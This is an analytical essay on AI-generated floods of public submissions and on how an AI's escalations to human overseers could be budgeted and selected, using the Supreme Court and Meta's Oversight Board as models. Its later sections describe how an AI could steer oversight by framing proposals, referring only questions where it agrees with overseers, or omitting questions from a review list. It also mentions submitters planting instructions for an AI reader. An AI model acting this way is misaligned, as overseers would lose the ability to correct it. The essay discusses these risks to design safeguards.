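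It is also unclear how many of these submissions were written with AI. RadicalxChange does not estimate how many supporters used it, and most people can write 94 words without help. The track had received more than 500,000 visitors since 2021, so the campaign needed responses from fewer than one in a hundred of them. A popular business and a social media appeal could have produced much of the total without AI.

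The number of submissions also had little bearing on the city's reason for refusing. Under state law, professional planners make most of these decisions instead of elected councillors, and the planners had objected to the loss of parking. Thousands of supportive messages show that people like the track, but the visitor numbers had already shown that. The operator had a more relevant argument, based on state transport data, that the car park had filled up only a handful of times during 84 major events. That argument would be just as strong in one letter as in 3,682. Counting submissions doesn't help a planner with little time find arguments like it.

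### Drafts that take longer to fix than to write

AI can also add to the work of officials who serve a legislature. Lawyers in the Office of the Legislative Counsel turn ideas from members of the US House into bills. By August, error-filled AI drafts were overwhelming the office, according to a Politico story summarised in *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (Moon, 2026). Congressional staff were using Claude and ChatGPT to write legislation, and *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that the lawyers spent longer repairing these drafts than they would have spent writing the bills themselves.

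RadicalxChange adds that requests to the office rose by 72% in the first 60 days of this Congress. This was in early 2025, just after a new president and a new Senate majority took office, which could have increased the demand for bills even without AI. The reports about faulty drafts came some 17 months later. The increase is evidence that the office was under pressure, but it doesn't show how much of that pressure came from AI.

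If the office received more requests and each took longer on average, the two increases would multiply. Suppose the office used to receive 100 requests and spend four hours on each, for a total of 400 hours. If requests rise by 72%, and half of them are AI drafts that take five hours to repair while the rest still take four, the total is 774 hours, nearly twice as much.

A finished-looking draft may take the lawyer longer, because they have to work out what the member wanted and check every reference to existing law. A one-page note on the bill's purpose would probably be more useful. An office in this position could refuse drafts and ask for such a note, and members could still use AI to clarify their ideas.

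Some mass submissions are meant to waste the recipient's time. In December 2023, Conservatives on a committee of Canada's House of Commons filed about 19,600 amendments to a bill on jobs in the move to cleaner energy. The governing Liberals accused them of using AI. The accusation isn't proof, and a much simpler program could produce thousands of amendments by changing a word or a date each time. Better summaries would not solve the problem, because even if every member understood every amendment, voting on them all at one a minute would take about 327 hours. A committee needs the power to group amendments or decline to vote on some.

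### Limits on length, format and number

A word limit is the most direct remedy for long submissions. If a court accepts a summary of up to 1,000 words and opens the attachments only when the summary gives a reason to, a judge no longer has to read all of a 4,000-page letter. AI makes such a limit easier for the public to meet, because it can help people shorten a rambling account. But a limit of 500 words would have done almost nothing in Sydney, where the average submission was under 100 words. A limit could also do harm in a complicated case if the decisive fact is on page 30 and the sender doesn't realise that it matters.

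Web forms can ask for particular facts in separate boxes, so a computer can check some answers automatically and elegant legal prose gives the applicant no advantage. TNO's *When AI floods government services* recommends investing in structured forms and digital identity, and notes that governments could sometimes abolish the application altogether by paying benefits automatically to those who qualify. Automatic payment would be the best option for benefits that depend only on facts the government already holds. It would not work for a planning consultation, which is partly meant to find objections that officials have not thought of and so would not have put on a form.

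Most of the flooded services in the survey by Schmitz and colleagues accept free text, often of any length. This may be because forms protect against floods, or because officials don't notice AI use when people submit only short answers. Governments had redesigned a service in response to 13 of the 84 surges, and all 13 changes were small. South Korea, for instance, introduced a tool to check that the case numbers in court filings were real. Larger changes can take years, so an office already facing a surge can't rely on them.

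A cap per person stops one sender from taking up most of the reviewers' attention. The STOC 2027 conference in theoretical computer science, for example, allows five papers per author. A cap does not limit the total, since 1,000 authors could still send 5,000 papers. It also would not have helped in Sydney if each submission came from a different supporter. Caps work best against people who each send hundreds of requests, such as those who repeatedly file meritless lawsuits.

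A cap also requires a way to tell senders apart. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity for the most exposed services because it would let a computer enforce the limit. Four of the countries they examined (Denmark, Estonia, Singapore and South Korea) have compulsory digital identity systems, yet suspected floods occurred in at least three of them. The affected services may not have used the system, but having one is not enough. In a consultation on energy policy, Japanese authorities used a cruder method, blocking some senders by their internet addresses. This can also block innocent people who share an address, and a determined sender can switch to another.

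### What a fee selects for

A fee replaces some of the effort that AI has removed. In the example of the 10,000 people, an $80 fee on top of $10 worth of effort would bring the cost of a letter back to $90. If everyone had the same amount of money, 500 people in each half would write, and the office would receive 1,000 letters, all from people who cared a great deal. That would be better than the situation before AI in every respect except the number of people heard.

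However, willingness to pay also depends on wealth. Suppose the half who find writing hard are also poorer, and would pay at most $50 to be heard even when they care as much as anyone. None of them would pay the fee. The remaining 500 letters would all come from the half who sent most of the letters before AI, so the fee would shut out the people whom AI had newly enabled to write.

Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests after what it described as a wave of AI-generated ones. Schmitz and colleagues say such measures appear effective, but they did not measure the results of any response. They also point out that many jurisdictions prohibit fees for welfare applications and that a fee may not stop a hostile sender. A flat fee also gives no one a reason to write less, because it is the same for a 4,000-page letter as for a one-page letter.

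A refundable deposit would better separate strong claims from weak ones. With a $50 deposit that the office returns if the claim succeeds, someone with a 90% chance of success expects to lose $5, and someone with a 10% chance expects to lose $45. People who can't spare $50 for several months would still need an exemption. A deposit makes little sense for comments on a public plan, because comments don't succeed or fail the way claims do.

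In the Netherlands, people can object to the official valuation of their property, and firms had been filing objections on their behalf and collecting fees for doing so. A reform stopped the firms from collecting fees on certain kinds of request. Measures like this reduce the incentive to file in bulk without charging people who file their own objections. They will become less useful if a free chatbot can do what the firms did.

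### Letting a machine read first

The most common response in the survey was for governments to use AI to handle submissions. They introduced AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases, usually for a single step, such as detecting fake medical certificates in Brazil or analysing the sentiment of comments on local plans in Britain. Sentiment is a poor measure for a planning consultation. In Sydney, it would have shown that nearly everyone supported the track but given the planners no information about parking.

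A summary of the arguments would be more useful, but officials who read only the summary can't tell what it has left out. If they also read a random sample of the submissions, they could find some of the omissions and would then know the summary was unreliable. In a sample of 300 from Sydney's 3,682, an official would have about a 95% chance of seeing a point made in 1% of the submissions. At 94 words each, those 300 would take under two hours to read.

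Sampling is much worse at finding a point that only one person makes. A single letter about an unmapped gas pipe would have an 8% chance of being among the 300. An AI is more useful here because it can read every submission and pick out those that differ from the rest. To test whether it does, the office could add a few made-up submissions with unusual objections, then remove them before anyone makes a decision. Some of these should include text meant to influence the AI, since people who know that an AI will read their letters first can put instructions to it in them.

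RadicalxChange proposes software that counts different viewpoints instead of messages. It groups people who tend to agree with each other and looks for positions that draw support from several groups. Ten thousand letters that make the same point would count as one view from one group, so a campaign would gain nothing by sending more. In theory, this removes the incentive behind many floods of submissions and stops the largest group from drowning out everyone else.

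The method also discards information that can matter, such as how many people object. If a factory would make 10,000 people ill and they all write to say so, their number is a good reason to refuse it. Support across several groups, unlike volume, is hard for a single campaign to produce honestly, but a campaigner can use AI to invent citizens who disagree about everything except the point the campaigner wants to win. To catch this, RadicalxChange relies on checking where submissions come from, which adds some of the friction the proposal is meant to avoid.

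RadicalxChange writes that "none of this is experimental" and points to projects in Taiwan, Japan and the United States, but it gives no measurements from them. Its proposal to the US House is more cautious, suggesting a trial in five to ten members' offices to measure how many hours the software saves and how accurate its summaries are. That trial would be worth running, especially if staff in some offices read the same letters without the software for comparison.

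A survey of randomly chosen residents is better than either approach for finding out how many people hold a view, because campaigners can't increase their share of a random sample by writing more letters. Officials could then use submissions to learn what arguments exist and surveys to learn how widely people share them.

### Friction or capacity

Governments have to decide whether to make submissions harder to send or to increase their capacity to handle them. Schmitz and colleagues expect that making submissions harder to send would usually prevent a collapse. They also think it plausible that governments will default to this, because barriers such as fees are quick to introduce. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* presents that possibility mainly as a warning. The danger is that offices will wait until a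 surge has arrived, when only barriers can be introduced quickly enough.

So far, governments have only partly behaved that way. They added barriers in 14 of the 84 cases and introduced AI tools in 21. But most of those tools are small and the surges have been moderate, so a government under more pressure might still resort to barriers.

RadicalxChange argues for expanding capacity because friction applies equally to a coordinated campaign of bots and a citizen who has finally found the right words. This is a strong objection to fees but a weaker one to word limits, which take little from a citizen with a clear point. Expanding capacity also has a drawback. If an office uses AI to handle ten times as many letters with the same staff, each letter gets about a tenth as much human attention, and the public may not realise when only a machine has read a letter.

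The right response depends largely on what the submission is for. Someone who files a court claim or appeals against a refused benefit is entitled to a decision on their own case, which a summary of other people's claims cannot provide. The case for adding capacity is strongest for these submissions, and word limits and forms can reduce the time each one takes. Fees are hardest to justify here because they can deny people something the law already gives them.

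Consultation comments are different, because officials need to consider the arguments but don't need to answer everyone who makes them. Grouping identical letters loses very little if someone reads a sample from each group and the office tells the public how it handled the letters. Some governments already do a rougher version of this; Schmitz and colleagues report that authorities in Germany and Japan have dismissed consultation responses in batches. Dismissing a batch without first checking it for unusual points would discard the information the consultation was supposed to collect.

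### Why an AI's own questions are easier to limit

The designers of an AI can set how many matters it escalates, while a council has no such control over how many residents object to a plan. The designers can give the AI a review budget, require a short standard format and make it merge duplicate questions before anyone sees them, without taking away anybody's right to be heard. They can also change an AI that escalates too much, whereas a government that tried to train its citizens to complain less would be abusing its power.

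The escalation budget has to cover all copies of the AI together. If a government runs 1,000 agents and allows each one five escalations a day, officials could receive 5,000 a day. Conferences that cap submissions per author have the same problem, because the total still grows with the number of authors. The agents need a shared queue, ordered by how much each escalation would gain from human review, whichever agent sends it.

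Officials also can't treat a well-written escalation from an AI as a sign that the matter is important. Three careful pages might take a human colleague an afternoon, which suggests that the colleague thinks the matter is serious, but an AI can write them just as easily about a trivial matter. Officials have to rely instead on the AI's estimate of the stakes, which is useful only if someone regularly checks those estimates against what happened.

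A budget for human review does not cover an AI that helps a citizen write to the government. When a user asks a chatbot to appeal against a parking fine, the decision to appeal is the user's, and a developer that rationed appeals would be deciding who gets to use a public service. But the appeal may go to the same officials who review the government's own AI. If public submissions triple in a month, those officials have less time for questions from the government's AI, so that AI's review budget should shrink until they catch up or the government hires more people.

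## How the US Supreme Court and Meta's Oversight Board choose their cases

The US Supreme Court can choose nearly all the cases it decides, a power called docket control. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has this power too. Both can turn away almost everything people send them, whereas a council has to accept every comment on a building plan. The Court and the Board choose cases largely for their effect on other cases, as an AI would have to do if it could ask a legislature only ten questions a year.

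| | Requests received | Cases heard or decided | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, 2023 Term | 4,223 | 69 | 61 |
| Supreme Court, 2024 Term | 3,856 | 73 | 53 |
| Oversight Board, 2023 | almost 400,000 | 53 | 7,500 |
| Oversight Board, 2024 | 558,235 | 65 | 8,600 |

The Court's figures come from the Supreme Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025), and the Board's from Social Media Today and the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The ratios are approximate because the Court may receive a request in one term and hear the case in a later one, and one Board decision can cover several appeals. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court set to release 35 rulings by July as arguments end* (2026) reported that the Court heard 58 cases in the 2025 Term. Ballotpedia's *Robe & Gavel* (2026) reported that it had accepted 24 for the next term by mid-July.

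### From a petition to an argued case

Someone who loses in a lower court can ask the Supreme Court to take the case by filing a petition for certiorari. Under the Court's Rule 10, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court Rule 10*, review is "not a matter of right" and requires "compelling reasons". One is a conflict between two federal appeals courts on the same important question. Such a conflict means the question keeps coming up and people in different parts of the country get different answers. A Supreme Court ruling binds every lower court. Under the same rule, the Court rarely takes a case just because the lower court got the facts wrong or misapplied a rule it had stated correctly.

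The justices rely on law clerks, the young lawyers who assist them, instead of reading every petition themselves. Since 1972, most justices have pooled their clerks, so each petition goes to one clerk, who writes a memo for all the participating justices and recommends whether to hear the case. If seven justices with four clerks each take part, each clerk covers about 138 petitions a year, or fewer than three a week. If every justice's clerks worked separately, each clerk would cover 964 a year.

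The Chief Justice then circulates a list of petitions worth discussing, and any justice can add to it. The Court denies the rest without discussion. Accepting a case takes the votes of only four of the nine justices (the "rule of four"), although winning it usually takes five, so a minority can make the Court answer a question that the majority would rather avoid.

### From an appeal to a Board decision

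Users can appeal to the Oversight Board once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals process. The Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024) sets out how it chooses among these appeals. Staff filter them by criteria that the Board and its selection committee have set, read those that remain and draw up a longlist. The committee cuts this to a shortlist. Meta's lawyers then remove any case the Board is not allowed to review, for instance because a ruling could expose Meta to criminal liability. The committee selects from the remaining cases by majority vote, and a panel of five members decides each case it selects.

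Spending one minute on each appeal from 2024 would take staff about 9,300 hours, or more than four years of one person's work. The first filter therefore rules out most appeals before anyone at the Board reads them.

The Oversight Board (2025) gives "importance and precedential impact" as examples of selection criteria in its bylaws. Meta can also refer cases that are "significant and difficult", meaning they have serious or widespread effects and there are strong arguments on both sides. The Board may reject these referrals. Meta referred only eight cases in 2024, but they didn't have to compete with half a million appeals. The Board gave 34 cases a standard or expedited review that year, so Meta's referrals could have made up nearly a quarter of them. The other 31 decisions were summary decisions on posts where Meta had already reversed itself.

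### How far one decision reaches

Meta has seven days to carry out a ruling on a post. It must also look for "identical content with parallel context" and treat it the same way if it has the technical and operational capacity. The same photograph with a different caption might not count. Meta judges both whether a post is similar enough and whether acting on it is feasible. Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) contained a similar promise about copies and an expectation that panels would generally follow past decisions.

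The Board's recommendations can affect many more posts than its rulings. After a 2022 case about a video of a sexual assault in India, the Board recommended an exception for posts that raise awareness of such abuse. In the three months from December 2024, more than 15,000 posts met the new criteria. At its 2024 rate, the Board would need more than two centuries to decide that many cases one by one, though Meta might have left some of the posts up anyway.

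Another recommendation concerned "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", which had caused more removals than any other single word. After Meta relaxed its rule on the word, the Board found 19.5% more daily posts containing it among those with over 50,000 views. This is weaker evidence, because the Board compared two periods without a control group, and the wars in Gaza and Lebanon could also have changed how often people used the word.

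Meta does not have to follow the Oversight Board's recommendations. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* says Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300, a figure that includes work Meta had reported but not yet finished or proved. According to the annual report, published information showed that by August 2025 Meta had fully implemented 60 recommendations and partly implemented 47, together about a third of the total. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* points out that even the Board's rulings have force only for as long as Meta agrees that they do.

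### Counting the cases an answer settles

An AI that can ask very few questions should value each one by the total gain across all the cases its answer settles, minus whatever earlier answers have already gained in those cases. Let g(i, q) be the gain in case i if people answer question q and the AI applies the answer. If two answers cover the same case, assume that the AI uses the better one. The value of a set S of answered questions is then

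V(S) = Σᵢ (the largest g(i, q) among the questions q in S)

and the added value of a new question q is V(S with q) − V(S).

Suppose an AI may ask two of these four questions.

| Question | Cases settled | Gain per case | Total gain if asked alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Q2 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Q3 | 40, of which Q2 also settles 35 | 0.4 | 16 |
| Q4 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Choosing by gain per case picks Q1 and Q4, for a total gain of 14. Choosing by total gain picks Q2 and Q3. But once people have answered Q2, Q3 improves only five more cases and adds 5 × 0.4 = 2, so the pair gains 22. Choosing by added value starts with Q2, after which Q1 would add 8, Q4 would add 6 and Q3 would add 2. It therefore picks Q1 next, for a total gain of 28, the most any pair can achieve. A third slot would go to Q4 and add 6, so the shadow price is 6.

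The Board's staff do something similar when they note which earlier decisions set a precedent for a shortlisted case. The Board can also combine appeals that raise the same question. For example, a 2026 decision in its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* settled four users' appeals about graphic posts meant to raise awareness.

Choosing one question at a time does not always produce the best set. Suppose question A settles ten cases, B settles ten others, and C settles six of A's and six of B's, with a gain of 1 per case. An AI that can refer two questions picks C first, for a gain of 12, and then A or B, which adds only 4. Its total gain is 16, but choosing A and B would have gained 20.

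Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that the loss from this method has a limit. With k questions, it achieves at least

1 − (1 − 1/k)^k

of the best possible total. That is 75% for two questions and 65% for ten, and it never falls below about 63%. To see why, consider the gap between the AI's total so far and the best possible total. Asking all k questions in the best set would close the gap, so at least one of them must close 1/k of it or more. The AI picks whichever question adds most, so it closes at least that much. Each pick therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap, and k picks leave at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original one.

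The proof assumes that every question takes up one slot and that the AI knows the gains. If one question needs five hours of debate and another needs ten minutes, the AI also has to account for that difference. The proof also assumes that another answer never lowers the total, but a new answer could lower it by contradicting an old one and leaving officials unsure which to follow.

Finally, a question must never add more value after other questions are answered than it would have added before. Some questions break this condition because their answers are useful only together. For example, permission to share medical records "in an emergency" is of little use without a definition of an emergency, and vice versa, so neither question looks worth asking on its own. The AI should offer the two as a package and compare its value with what two separate questions would gain.

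### When the answer does not fit

An answer that settles many cases can also spread a mistake. Meta keeps banks of banned images and automatically removes any post that matches an image in them. Its reviewers once wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank. The Board says an error like this can repeat across thousands or even millions of posts.

Suppose the answer to Q2 suits only 30 of its 40 cases, and applying it to the other ten does 1 unit of harm in each. Q2's total gain drops from 20 to 30 × 0.5 − 10 = 5, which is less than the gain from Q1 or Q4. If the AI recognises the ten exceptions and leaves them alone, Q2 still gains 15. The people who answer should therefore state which facts their answer depends on, and the AI should treat a case without those facts as unsettled. Someone else should check where the AI has applied the answer, because reading it too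 broadly would make the AI's questions look more valuable than they were.

Counting cases can also prevent a rare but serious question from ever being reviewed. If ten questions worth 20 each arrive every year and a body can answer ten, it will never choose Q1. That maximises the total gain if the estimates are right, since giving Q1 a slot would reduce the total by 12. But estimates are least reliable for unusual cases, because there are few past examples. The Board has a faster route for urgent cases, which it used for two decisions in 2024. An AI should likewise keep a slot for questions whose worst plausible outcome is severe, even if their average estimate is low.

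People may also deserve an answer to a serious complaint even if few others share it. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews disputes between EU users and social media platforms, comes closer to giving them one. Its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes in the year to September. The centre more than doubled its review team to keep up, and it overturned the platform's decision in about three-quarters of the cases where it could review the content. This suggests that a body hearing a few dozen cases a year passes over many people with good complaints, though it doesn't mean that platforms are usually wrong, since people mostly dispute decisions they think are wrong. People would still need an ordinary appeal even if general questions were referred to a legislature or court.

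### Who gets heard

People who choose among thousands of petitions look for signs that a case matters. *Court Procedures* describes how interest groups and law firms filed briefs in a dispute over race in university admissions before the Supreme Court had agreed to hear it. Their effort was a strong signal that the case would affect many others. Caldeira and Wright found in 1988 that such briefs made the Court more likely to hear a case even when the filers opposed a hearing, presumably because opposition also shows that a case is important.

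These signals favour people with money and good lawyers. Reuters reported in 2014 that 66 lawyers, fewer than 1% of those who had petitioned the Court, were involved in 43% of the cases it accepted over nine years. Some of this advantage may come from these lawyers choosing strong cases. But most petitioners cannot afford such lawyers. In the 2024 Term, 2,527 of the 3,856 filings came from people who had asked the Court to waive its fees because they could not pay.

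The clerks' pool also affects which cases the Court hears. Stras (2007) found in *The Supreme Court's Gatekeepers* that pool clerks recommended fewer cases than the justices accepted. A clerk who recommends a bad case may be embarrassed when the Court has to dismiss it, while hardly anyone notices when a clerk advises against a good petition. A bank that regulators punish only for failing to report has the opposite incentive, so it reports everything.

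Because several justices read the same memo, one clerk's oversight can affect all of them. The justices seem to make some allowance for who wrote it. Black, Boyd and Bryan (2014) studied petitions discussed between 1986 and 1993 and found that a justice's agreement with another justice's clerk depended partly on how close their politics were. Readers of an AI's summary may not know which way it leans, which would make any bias harder to correct for.

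Appeals to the Oversight Board are also a poor guide to who needs a hearing. In 2024, 33% came from the United States and Canada, and 3% came from sub-Saharan Africa. These shares depend on who knows about the Board as well as who has suffered from Meta's mistakes. Users also need an active account to appeal, so people cannot appeal if Meta has disabled their only account.

In its first five years, the Board did not review Meta's approach to disabling accounts, although this is a heavier penalty than removing a post. It began only when Meta and the Board agreed on a first case, which *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) presents as a milestone. A co-chair said the two sides had discussed such cases for well over a year and that it was too soon to promise users a formal route (Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*). On December 2, the Board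 announced that it would examine another disabled account, an Instagram profile that displayed Romanian fascist leaders and had a racial slur in its name (Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026)).

### How choosing the question can steer the answer

The legal scholar Alexander Bickel defended the Supreme Court's control of its docket as one of its "passive virtues", because it lets the Court avoid political fights until a lasting principle is at stake. *The Active Vices* (Johnson, 2023) uses the median voter theorem to examine a more active power, the choice of which questions to decide. According to the theorem, if the options lie along a line and every member of a body prefers options closer to their own favourite, the median member's favourite beats any alternative in a majority vote. The median member has as many colleagues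 on one side as on the other.

Suppose an AI asks a committee how long to keep records of citizens' conversations with it. The current limit is 90 days, and the median member wants 30. If members can propose any number, they should settle on 30. But if the AI asks only whether to delete the records immediately, the median member prefers zero to 90 because it is closer to 30. Everyone who wants less than 30 agrees, so the proposal passes. A proposal of 80 days would also pass, because it is closer than 90 to what most members want. Even though every member votes freely, the AI could get any limit below 90 by choosing what to propose, or keep 90 by not asking. If members could amend the proposal, they would change it to 30.

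An AI can also steer decisions by choosing which subjects come up, as party leaders do in Congress. Suppose there are 20 policy questions, and the AI's preferred answer matches the committee's on 12. If the AI refers 10 of those 12 and decides the rest itself, the committee endorses its answer every time and never considers the eight questions on which they disagree. An AI that had learned in training to prefer approval could come to do this without intending to.

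A body's record on the cases it hears is poor evidence about the cases it doesn't hear. *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics* notes that the Supreme Court reversed about 60% of the cases it heard in the 20th century, while the federal appeals courts reversed about 30%. The most likely reason is that the justices pick cases they want to reverse. Similarly, if a committee overruled 60% of the decisions an AI referred to it, or none of them, that share would not show how often the AI was wrong across all its decisions.

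### Sharing the choice with the AI

There is still a good case for letting the AI do the first sorting. Calculating a question's added value requires knowing how many cases it would settle and which of them earlier answers already cover. If the AI makes a million decisions a year, a person working full time would need more than eight years to read them at one minute each. Human selectors also have their own biases, as the evidence from the Supreme Court shows.

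Letting members choose their own cases would keep the AI from making the final decision about what they review. The AI could send 40 candidate questions for ten slots, each with an estimate of the cases an answer would settle and what it would gain. Reading them at five minutes each would take members three hours and 20 minutes, less than one five-hour debate. Members should be able to reword questions and add their own, and a minority should be able to force a question onto the list, as four Supreme Court justices can with a case.

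A review body's refusal to hear a question should not count as approval of the AI's view. When the Supreme Court denies a petition, the lower court's ruling stands for the people in that case, but the denial sets no national precedent. An AI could likewise keep deciding cases that raise a question the body declined, without treating the question as settled.

The power to choose cases does not help with questions that never reach the list. The Oversight Board could not choose cases about disabled accounts while Meta did not let it review them. Petitions from the people affected can reveal such gaps. In its charter, the Board promises people an accessible way to request review, and on its appeal form it asks why it should hear the case and how the decision could affect others. An AI's overseers could reserve two of the ten slots for questions that come from petitions. Someone other than the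 AI should sort the petitions and group them by the question they raise, because many will be complaints about the AI.

Choosing a share of cases at random gives reviewers a chance to see questions that neither the AI nor any petitioner has raised. In *The Lottery Docket*, Epps and Ortman (2018) propose that the Supreme Court add cases drawn at random from the appeals courts' final judgments. They want the justices to hear "some unquestionably unimportant cases" (quoted in the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Report*). This would show the justices how the law works in ordinary disputes and let lower courts know that any decision could be reviewed. A review in Jotwell agrees that the justices get a distorted view of the law when they choose cases based on outside briefs and conflicts between courts.

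A small lottery would be a weak deterrent, though. The regional appeals courts received 41,824 filings in the 2025 financial year. If they decide about that many cases a year and the Supreme Court draws ten, each case has about a one in 4,000 chance of being drawn.

A lottery works better for an AI if it draws from policy questions instead of individual cases. In the 20-question example, the AI kept back ten questions, and the committee would have disagreed with it on eight. By drawing two of the ten at random, the committee would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one disagreement. In the four-question example, asking Q2 and then drawing the second question at random from the other three would reduce the gain modestly, from 28 to an average of 25.3. But someone independent has to compile the list for the draw, since an AI that wrote it could leave out questions to avoid having them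 reviewed.
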